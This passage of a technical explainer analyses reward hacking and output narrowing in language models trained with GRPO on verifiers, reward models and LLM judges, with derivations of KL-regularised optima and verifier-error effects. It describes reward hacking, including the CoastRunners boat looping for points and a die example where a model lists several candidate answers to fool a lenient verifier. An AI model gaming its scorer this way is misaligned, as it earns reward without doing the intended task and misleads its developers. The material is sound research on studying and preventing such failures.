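# Reward hacking and the narrowing of outputs when generative models are trained by reinforcement learning on automated scores

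## How automated scores train a generative model

A generative model produces text, images or other material by sampling from a probability distribution. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one, and repeats until the answer is complete. It learns these probabilities in pretraining by imitating a very large body of existing text. Developers usually train it further, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A program or another neural network now supplies nearly all of these rewards.

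Training on automated scores can have two unwanted effects. One is reward hacking, in which the model may get high scores without doing what its developers meant the scores to measure. The other is narrowing, in which the range of its answers may shrink, so that acceptable formats, languages or methods become rare or vanish. In the extreme form of narrowing, called mode collapse, nearly all probability falls on one or a few kinds of output. Reward hacking and narrowing are easy to confuse because both change the model's outputs while its score rises.

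### One training step

The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for updating the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still used it to train separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other domains.

A step begins with a prompt $q$. The policy generates a group of $G$ outputs $o_1, \dots, o_G$, and a scorer gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each output, which expresses how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

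$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 outputs are correct and the scorer returns 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct output then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If only one of the 16 were correct, it would get about +3.87, so a correct output has more weight when correct outputs are rare. If all 16 outputs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

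Finally the algorithm changes the model's parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over many prompts:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of output $o_i$ under the updated policy $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Training pushes $\rho_i$ up when the advantage is positive and down when it is negative. The clipping removes the incentive to move any output's probability very far in one update. The last term penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. Developers vary this recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, leaves out both the division by the standard deviation and the drift penalty.

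### Scorers in place of human graders

In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step for the first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, used 32 questions with 16 outputs each, and training ran for 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million outputs to grade, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. People could not read them all fast enough for training to continue. Human preferences are also noisy and hard to observe, as Wang, Tian and colleagues note in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Developers use three kinds of automated scorer instead.

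A verifier checks an output against an answer key, a test suite or a rule, and usually returns 0 or 1. The mathematics verifier in *Olmo 3* puts the final answer into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer using SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra. For code, a verifier runs the generated program on test cases.

Many requests have no answer key, so developers often score outputs with a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two outputs people or other models prefer. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another language model had compared. The developers had the language model judge each pair four times, shuffled the order of the answers to offset a bias towards one position, and kept the chosen and rejected answers comparable in length over the whole dataset.

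An LLM judge is a language model that grades outputs directly, often with a rubric. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains models to write long research answers. Its judge scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every item of a rubric specific to the question, and each item has a weight.

A project may combine several scorers. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. In the last stage, which ran for 1,700 steps, it used preference rewards only in the final 400. Favoring rule-based scoring is reasonable, though a rule can also score an output incorrectly.

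### The KL penalty and pass@k

The drift term in the objective is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty. It compares the policy with the reference model, normally the copy from before reinforcement learning. Lambert explains in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that one can estimate it by sampling outputs from the policy, taking the log-probability of each under both models, and averaging the difference. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the ideal policy is the reference model reweighted towards high-reward outputs.

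The penalty falls mainly on outputs that the reference model would seldom produce, and it does little to stop the policy from dropping outputs that the reference model did produce. If half of the reference model's answers to a question are fractions, a policy that gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions, has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. At the β of 0.001 that *DeepSeek-R1* used, the penalty is 0.0007, compared with advantages of around 1. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not measure the total distance from the starting model. Many recent recipes have no such penalty. Lambert reports that in his team's work on terminal agents, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero.

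Researchers often track the range of a policy's abilities with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. For example, suppose one policy solves each of two problems half of the time, while a second policy always solves one and never solves the other. Both have an average pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 8 the first reaches 0.996 and the second is still at 0.5. A policy can therefore improve on pass@1 while its pass@k at large k falls.

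### Errors in the score

A false negative is a good output that the scorer rejects, and a false positive is a bad output that it accepts. Whether an output is good depends on what the designers intend. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, point out that a correct answer reached through invalid steps is a success if only the answer matters and a false positive if the reasoning matters too. Their simplest example of a false negative comes from a program that compares answers as strings of characters and so treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Such an error can be confirmed without a human. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) uses the fact that a verifier is wrong if it rejects a rewrite of the reference answer that provably preserves its meaning.

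The distribution of a verifier's errors matters as well as their number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, given whether the output is correct, the error is independent of both the prompt and the output. A verifier that rejects each correct answer with a probability of one in five makes random errors, and its error rates stay constant throughout training. A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the output, such as a decimal point. The policy can learn to avoid or trigger this kind of error, so its rate can change during training. If a verifier rejects correct answers only when they contain decimals, its false negative rate drops to zero once the policy stops writing decimals, even though the verifier has not changed.

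The acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs in a class that the scorer rewards. Random error lowers it equally for every class, but systematic error can leave it at 100% for fractions and lower it to 20% for decimals.

### Output classes and task classes

An output class is a kind of answer to the same prompt, defined by its format, language, style or method of solution. The probabilities of all possible outputs to a prompt add up to one, so a class can become more likely only if outputs outside it become less likely. GRPO adds to this competition between classes by comparing each output with the others in its group.

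Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) showed the competition in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining small models from scratch on mathematics datasets with recognisable formats. Some datasets had solutions written in code, and one had solutions in ordinary prose. They then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Within the first pass over the training questions, a 150-million-parameter model that began with a mixture of three formats was writing almost exclusively in one of the code formats.

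A task class is a kind of prompt, such as geometry problems or requests in Swahili. Each prompt has its own distribution and, in GRPO, its own group, so task classes do not compete for probability on a prompt. They do share the model's parameters, so an update that improves geometry can also affect answers in Swahili, for better or worse. *DeepSeekMath* used reinforcement learning on questions from only two mathematics datasets, and the model's score on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark outside that training, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. In one result that Gupta and Joshi tabulate, training a small Llama model with an uncorrected noisy verifier was accompanied by a fall from 73.9 to 43.9 on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge.

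An output class may become rare because training has shifted its probability to another class of outputs for the same prompt. Performance on a task class may get worse even though the task class does not compete with another for probability and was never scored. A study of a single prompt cannot detect damage to a task class, and a benchmark average can hide the loss of an output class.

### Reward hacking and the boat race

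Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is older than language models. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of reward hacking by an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players would normally try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

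The learning algorithm worked correctly in this case. It raised the probability of whatever earned points, and the fault lay in using points as a stand-in for racing. Reward hacking requires only that a high-scoring behaviour turn up during sampling and that the update reinforce it. The agent does not need to understand the scorer or intend to deceive.

### Four changes that can look alike

One example prompt is "A fair die is thrown once. What is the probability of an even number?" It doesn't specify a format, so 1/2, 0.5 and 50% are equally good answers. The table gives invented counts for 100 sampled answers before training and after each of four different training runs.

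| | 1/2 | 0.5 | 50% | Wrong | Correct in fact | Rewarded by the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 60 | depends on the scorer |
| Wrong outputs disappear | 50 | 33 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Good outputs become rarer although the scorer is right | 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Good outputs become rarer because the scorer rejects them | 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 97 |
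| Bad outputs spread because the scorer accepts them | 15 | 10 | 5 | 70 | 30 | 100 |

When wrong outputs disappear, training has worked as intended. The three correct formats keep their proportions relative to one another, and decimals even become more common. But a measure that only counts distinct answers may show a loss of diversity, because the wrong answers were also distinct.

Good outputs can become rarer even when the verifier accepts all three formats. Here, fractions have taken over although the reward doesn't favour them. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar shift, but in most of their runs the dominant format was also the most accurate, so part of the shift came from removing errors. In one exception, a model pretrained on more of one dataset converged on that dataset's format, although another format was more accurate at first. In the run with three formats, pass@64 also declined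 towards the end while pass@1 had risen, which suggests that some of the lost outputs had been useful.

Training with a verifier that compares strings with "1/2" can produce the same answers. The outputs alone cannot show which of the two explanations is correct, so one has to give the verifier a correct decimal and see whether it returns 1. The training curve also overstates the improvement. This verifier would have rewarded only 30 of the original answers, so its score rises by 67 points while real accuracy rises by 40, and the other 27 points come from a change of format.

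In the last row, the verifier searches the whole output for any number equal to one half, so an output that lists "1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3" without choosing one passes. Listing has an advantage on hard questions, where a single answer is often wrong, and the shared parameters can spread the habit to easy questions like this one, where a plain correct answer would score just as well. This is reward hacking, and it is the only one of the four changes in which accuracy falls according to an independent scorer (a more trusted measure that played no part in training). Pass@k would barely show the drop, since pass@8 is still 0.94 with 30 correct answers in 100.

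## What reward maximisation does to rare outputs when the scorer is right

In one training run from the die example, fractions grew to 97 of every 100 answers, although the verifier also accepted decimals and percentages. This can happen with a correct scorer either because the best policy under the training objective produces few decimals, or because that policy produces plenty but training loses them before reaching it. To tell which happened, we need to know which policy would score highest if training worked perfectly.

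### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and let $R(y)$ be the reward for output $y$. Leaving aside GRPO's clipping and normalization, training with a KL penalty seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

To find it, multiply the reference model's probability for each output by an exponential of the reward:

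$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The constant $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $R(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = \beta\log\pi^*(y) + \beta\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

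The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends thinking of the procedure as matching a target distribution defined by the reward, the reference model and β.

In the ratio of two outputs' target probabilities, $Z$ cancels:

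$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

At the optimum, the odds between two outputs depend only on their odds in the reference model and on the difference in their rewards divided by β.

### Equal rewards and small gaps

If two outputs earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose a reference model answers a question correctly every time, with fractions in 90% of its answers and decimals in 10%. If both formats earn a reward of 1, the optimum is still 90% fractions and 10% decimals.

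Suppose the scorer gives fractions 1 and decimals 0.9. This may well be right, since fractions might be slightly clearer. With β at 0.05, the gap adds 0.1/0.05 = 2 to the log-ratio, which multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The odds in favour of fractions rise from 9:1 to about 66:1, and decimals fall to about 1.5% of answers. The table gives their share at the optimum for other values.

| β | No gap | Decimals score 0.01 lower | Decimals score 0.1 lower |
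|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 8.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 3.9% | 0.0005% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.0005% | 4 × 10⁻⁴³ % |

The last row uses the β of *DeepSeek-R1*. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, at this setting, a gap of 0.1 makes the better of two equally common outputs more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A gap of 0.0024 is enough to cut a class from 10% of outputs to 1%. Even if the scorer ranks every answer correctly, the optimum nearly eliminates answers that are almost as good as the best.

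A score gap can also favour the rare class. With β at 0.05, decimals would become as likely as fractions if they scored about 0.11 higher. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One high-reward region had a reward of 0.75 and was common in the reference distribution, while another had a reward of 1.0 and was rarer. The switch predicted from the formula was at a β of about 0.132, and in the simulation the preferred region changed somewhere between β values of 0.15 and 0.10.

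The magnification applies to reward gaps between individual outputs, and a difference in average accuracy between classes has a much milder effect. Suppose the verifier returns only 0 or 1, and fractions are correct 90% of the time and decimals 80%. At a small β the wrong answers disappear and the correct ones keep their original ratio of 0.81 to 0.08, so decimals fall from 10% to 9.0% of answers. The average rewards differ by 0.1 here too, but decimals lose one percentage point instead of nearly all of their share. Severe magnification therefore needs graded scores, such as those of reward models and LLM judges, or bonuses for length or style added to a correctness reward.

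### Does the objective specify collapse?

In the published version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues claim that under common settings, such as a small β and equal verifiable rewards, the target distribution tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region. The objective itself would then cause collapse, whichever algorithm optimizes it and whichever direction of the KL divergence serves as the penalty.

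The direction matters to the claim because many researchers expected it to decide the outcome. The usual penalty, called the reverse KL, averages over the policy's own outputs. The forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs, so it grows without limit if the policy stops producing something that the reference model produces. It looks like a natural safeguard for rare classes. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this penalty as well:

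$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)},$$

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. Outputs with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they again keep their old ratio. With a gap of 0.1 in the example above, decimals fall from 10% to 3.4% at a β of 0.05 and to 0.1% at a β of 0.001. Both penalties therefore concentrate the target, but not to the same degree. One answer in a thousand is rare, but a developer could still find it by sampling, which isn't true of the corresponding figure for the reverse KL.

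Dymetman's analysis seems at first to contradict the claim. With a binary reward, the exponential multiplies every correct output by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and leaves every wrong output at its old weight. As β approaches zero, the share of wrong outputs in the target goes to zero and the target becomes

$$p_*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{A_1} \quad\text{for correct } y, \qquad p_*(y) = 0 \quad\text{for wrong } y,$$

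where $A_1$ is the reference model's accuracy. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. It is what one would get by sampling from the reference model and throwing away the wrong answers, and among all policies that are always correct it is the closest to the reference model. In the die example, this is the healthy case in which only wrong outputs disappear.

GX-Chen and colleagues' result for equal rewards and Dymetman's filtered model are mathematically the same, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) lists the result as already known under the heading "RLVR is a filter" (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The two papers differ over what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have a high probability. By this standard, a policy that starts and ends with 99.9% fractions and 0.1% decimals has a collapsed target.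 If narrowing instead means a fall in the range of good outputs, the objective causes none in this case, but it leaves the original imbalance uncorrected. With graded rewards and a small β, however, the target does lose classes that the reference model had.

The filter property has to be checked prompt by prompt. Suppose that on one question 80% of the reference model's answers are correct and a tenth of those are decimals, while on a harder question only 10% are correct and half of those are decimals. Pooled over both questions, decimals make up 14% of correct answers. Perfect filtering raises the pooled share to 30% because both questions now contribute the same number of correct answers, but the share within each question doesn't change. *Wrong the Same Way* measured this kind of drift at 0.057 in its own test environment.

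GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a task with two equally good answers. The prompt asked for a random choice between 1 and 2, and either number in the right format earned a reward of 1. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. This is good evidence that collapse happens, but the optimum doesn't explain it well, because it would keep the two answers in their original ratio at any value of β. The runs that settled on 2 even reversed that ratio. Something in the training process must be adding to the imbalance.

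### How weakly the objective protects a rare class

At a small β, the filtered model is the best policy by only a tiny margin, because the penalty for dropping a class is small. In the example with 90% fractions and 10% decimals, a policy without decimals would be better than the filtered model at a β of 0.001 if it gave one more correct answer in every 9,000.

Dymetman argues that this becomes serious when the policy's architecture cannot represent the filtered model. A network can easily learn to produce one correct sequence, because it only has to make the right token likely at each position. To reproduce the reference model's proportions over all correct sequences, it must coordinate the probabilities at every point where those sequences diverge, and for some verifiers an autoregressive model (one that writes token by token) provably cannot do this. At a small β, gains in accuracy outweigh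 everything else, so training moves towards whichever highly accurate policies it can reach, and these tend to concentrate probability on few sequences.

His illustration is small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are the 27 three-token sequences drawn from 0, 1 and 2, and the nine whose first and last tokens match are correct. The base model produces a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The policy's choice of third token depends only on the second, so it cannot always make the third match the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the policy can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The six correct sequences with a different middle token, which have about 49% of the probability in the filtered model, had almost disappeared.

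Part of this loss is a real trade-off. In Dymetman's comparison, a policy of the same restricted type that stays much closer to the filtered model is correct only about 39% of the time. The restriction doesn't explain the last step, from three sequences to one, because a policy that draws its first token at random and then copies it twice also fits the restriction and is always correct. That policy can stay closer to the base model than one that always writes 000, so it scores higher on the penalized objective, but gradient ascent failed to reach it. Dymetman reports a similar failure without the restriction, when the policy could represent the filtered model exactly. Training from the base model still collapsed at a small β, but starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the problem.

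Researchers disagree about why outputs narrow. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that diversity falls because reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes the reverse KL to its target, which favours some high-probability regions and neglects others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also treat the choice of divergence as an overlooked cause of falling pass@k. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible policy reaches the same target whether it minimizes the forward or the reverse KL. All of them can be right under their own assumptions, because the direction changes the best attainable policy only when the policy cannot match the target. Nobody has measured how far a large language model is from being able to match it.

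### Training without a penalty

Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty before tool use. Without the penalty, the filtered model loses even its small advantage. With a binary reward, every policy that is always correct has an expected reward of 1, whether it uses one format or twenty. The objective doesn't favour any of these policies over the others, so the path training takes determines which one it reaches.

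A simple model shows the route. Give each output class $i$ one adjustable number $z_i$, called a logit, and set its probability to $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. When the policy samples a class and its advantage is positive, the update raises the logit of that class and lowers the others. Averaged over what the policy samples, the change in logit $i$ is proportional to

$$p_iA_i(1-p_i) - p_i\sum_{k\neq i}p_kA_k \;=\; p_iA_i - p_i\sum_k p_kA_k \;=\; p_iA_i.$$

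The last step uses the fact that advantages average to zero. For two classes, it follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_iA_i - p_jA_j.$$

If both classes are correct, they have the same positive advantage $A$, and the right-hand side is $(p_i - p_j)A$. The more probable class grows relative to the other only because the policy samples it, and therefore reinforces it, more often.

Suppose that a policy gives correct fractions 45% of the time, correct decimals 5% and wrong answers 50%. The correct answers have an advantage of 0.5 before any normalization, so the first update pushes the fraction logit by 0.225 and the decimal logit by 0.025. Solving the equations for the rest of training gives these values:

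| Wrong answers remaining | Decimals among correct answers, no penalty | Decimals among correct answers, KL-regularized optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 10% |

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the speed but not these values. The narrowing slows as errors disappear, because once every answer is correct, all advantages are zero and the model stops changing. The number of decimals that remain therefore depends on when training stops.

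*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same dynamics for any number of correct and incorrect methods and calls the result "the winner takes it all". If the scorer is better than chance, the correct method that starts with the highest probability eventually takes all the probability, and the other correct methods fall to zero. The result also covers noisy scorers, provided that their errors are random. Among incorrect methods, training pushes hardest against the most common one, so the remaining errors become more evenly spread. A count of all distinct outputs can therefore hide a loss of variety among the correct ones.

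The result fits the exceptional run of Zhao and colleagues in which training favoured the most common format over a more accurate one. Training reinforces a format more if it accounts for more of the correct answers in total, even when it also accounts for more of the errors. The fit is only suggestive, because their experiment was not designed to test this equation. Rad and colleagues' main experiment, on Python tasks, measures accuracy under artificial noise and provides little evidence about competition between correct methods.

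Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same equation for the log-ratio and conclude more broadly that collapse is inevitable whenever training maximizes expected reward, regardless of the exploration strategy, regularization or optimization algorithm. They also trained a policy with GRPO on a grid with several equally good, symmetric regions. In two dimensions, the policy put most of its probability on one region, even with an added bonus for randomness.

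The experiment supports the mechanism, but the claim that the effect is inevitable goes further than the theorem, which covers only ordinary gradient ascent on logits. Rad and colleagues describe a different update that maximizes the advantage minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. It multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta A_i}$, where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Two classes with equal advantages get the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed. This update also maximizes expected reward, but it doesn't favor the larger class. The winner-takes-all effect therefore comes from combining an objective that is indifferent between equally rewarded classes with the way ordinary gradient steps move logits. Developers train networks with roughly that kind of step, so the effect still matters in practice.

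Adding a penalty for diverging from the reference model replaces the reward of class $i$ in the equation with $R_i - \beta\log(p_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i})$. A class that has shrunk now gets a bonus, but the update still multiplies this bonus by the class's current probability. In the example, suppose decimals have fallen to 1% and no wrong answers remain. At a β of 0.001, the push on the decimal logit is about 0.00002, roughly ten thousand times smaller than the push that fractions received at the start. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the original proportions, but so slowly that a training run may end long before the policy reaches them. This probably explains why gradient ascent collapsed in Dymetman's example, and it may explain most of the runs in the choice between 1 and 2.

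When two classes start with similar probabilities, chance can determine which one wins, so a run can settle on an answer that was slightly less likely at the start. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. GRPO estimates each update from a small group of outputs, and the random error in that estimate shrinks only with the square root of the group's size. With 16 outputs and a class at 5%, 44% of groups contain no example of the class and so give it no direct reinforcement.

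### Nonzero probability and useful coverage

One objection is that a KL penalty rules out collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which trains a generator against a model that grades reasoning steps, gives a formal version of this argument. If the reference model gives every output some probability, then so does $\pi^*$, because a positive number multiplied by an exponential is never zero. The paper concludes that the generator cannot collapse to a deterministic or "low-support" distribution.

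The premise is correct, and it means the optimal policy can't be strictly deterministic. But a probability can be positive and still too small to matter. In the earlier example with a β of 0.001 and a gap of 0.1, decimals had a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so nobody will ever sample one. Even the milder fall from 10% to 1.5% cuts the chance of seeing at least one decimal in eight answers from 57% to 11%.

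Full support also doesn't distinguish collapsed policies from healthy ones. The formula that turns logits into probabilities never returns exactly zero, so a standard language model gives every sequence some probability, with or without a penalty. Dymetman's three-token policy had full support even when 99.6% of its outputs were the same sequence. A more useful test is whether a class is likely to appear in the number of samples a user or a training step will draw.

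When outputs have equal rewards, the optimum under the penalty not only has full support but also preserves the reference model's ratios between them exactly. However, the runs on the choice between 1 and 2 show that training may not reach this optimum.

### What one logit per class leaves out

In a real network, no class has its own logit. The class "answers with a fraction" covers many token sequences, and many of these begin with the same steps as answers that end in a decimal. Reinforcing a correct fraction makes the shared steps more likely, which also helps decimals, but it makes the decimal less likely at the token where the two answers diverge. The simple model therefore leaves out two effects, since a rare class can become more likely because it resembles a common correct class, or less likely because it resembles a common mistake.

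The model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit rewarded on one prompt can spread to others where it doesn't raise the score. This can change the ratio between two equally good classes of output on a prompt, even when neither the objective nor the competition within that prompt would have changed it. *Wrong the Same Way* therefore uses the filter as a baseline, and argues that sharing parameters across prompts can both suppress and amplify reward hacking.

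The theory also describes optima and long-run limits, whereas training runs are short. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on creative requests, using a reward model that gives graded scores. According to the formula, such scores should concentrate the policy's outputs on a few answers when β is small. After three passes over the training data, ten samples contained an average of 3.96 distinct kinds of answer, down from 4.01, a change well within the margin of error. A measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, while variety in wording rose. The reward increased from 10.94 to 14.80, so a policy's score can rise considerably before most of the narrowing predicted for the optimum happens.

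## What happens when the scorer's errors differ between output types

Training can make good outputs rarer even when the scorer is right. Most scorers also make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes depends on which outputs the scorer gets wrong. In the simplest case, the errors are random and affect every format and method equally.

### Random error and the sign of J

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the scorer accepts a correct output, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning depends on the difference between them, known as Youden's index:

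$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

A perfect scorer has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. If a scorer accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, its J is negative.

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $a$. The average reward is then $a\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}$. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives the expected advantages, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

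$$A_{\text{correct}} = (1-a)J, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -aJ.$$

For example, a scorer that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. At an accuracy of 40%, correct answers have an expected advantage of +0.3 and wrong ones −0.2. A perfect scorer would give +0.6 and −0.4, so the errors halve the signal without changing its direction. In this model, accuracy rises towards 100% when J is positive, stays constant when J is zero and falls when J is negative. Rad and colleagues conclude that, while J is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the accuracy it eventually reaches. They estimate that training at a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect scorer.

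The experimenters tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They used unit tests to check whether each program was correct, then flipped the rewards at random at chosen rates. The runs used groups of eight, no KL penalty and 1,410 updates. After training, they measured accuracy on 594 held-out problems and averaged each result over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
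|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The claim about fate is less well supported, because the noisy runs ended well below the clean one and 1,410 steps are too few to show whether they would have caught up. The theory also does not explain the size of the collapse in the last row. A J of −0.1 is a weaker signal than a J of 0.3, yet it moved accuracy by 12.6 points, compared with 2 or 3. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer answers that hit the length limit and get no reward, which would add false negatives and lower J further.

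A KL penalty makes the final accuracy depend on J even with unlimited training. At the regularized optimum, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of $e^{J/\beta}$ instead of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is equivalent to dividing β by J. With β at 0.1 and a starting accuracy of 12.8%, the best policy is correct 99.97% of the time under a perfect scorer and about 75% of the time when J is 0.3.

### False positives and false negatives at equal J

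Of the two runs at a J of 0.3, the one whose scorer makes only false negatives did better by 1.4 points. Rad and colleagues explain the gap with their formulas for the last phase of training. But those formulas predict faster convergence when there are no false negatives, so the run that did worse should have had the advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is a better explanation. It makes the difference in average advantage between correct and wrong outputs equal to J/σ. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the scorer with only false negatives rewards about 4% of programs, so σ is 0.19 and the difference is 1.6. The scorer with only false positives rewards 74% of programs, so σ is 0.44 and the difference is 0.7. These figures assume very large groups. In groups of eight, many of which contain no rewarded program, the difference is only about 25% larger for the scorer with only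 false negatives, but this still matches the direction of the observed result.

The same formula predicts that the ranking reverses on prompts the policy already solves more than half the time. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives on hard problems, but weak evidence that they do so in general.

### When acceptance rates differ between correct classes

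The analysis behind J assumes that all correct methods have the same expected advantage. A scorer that rejects decimals more often than fractions breaks this assumption. For group-relative training, Gupta and Joshi describe the theory of response-dependent errors as an open problem. The derivation and examples below answer part of it from the definition of the advantage and are not taken from a published study.

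Let output class $i$ make up a share $p_i$ of the answers to a prompt, and let the scorer reward its outputs with probability $s_i$. If every output in the class is correct, $s_i$ is the acceptance rate. The expected advantage before normalization is

$$A_i = s_i - \bar r, \qquad \bar r = \sum_k p_k s_k.$$

A class of correct outputs therefore has a positive advantage only while its acceptance rate exceeds the average reward. The average rises as the policy improves, so the advantage can become negative during training even though the class's acceptance rate has not changed.

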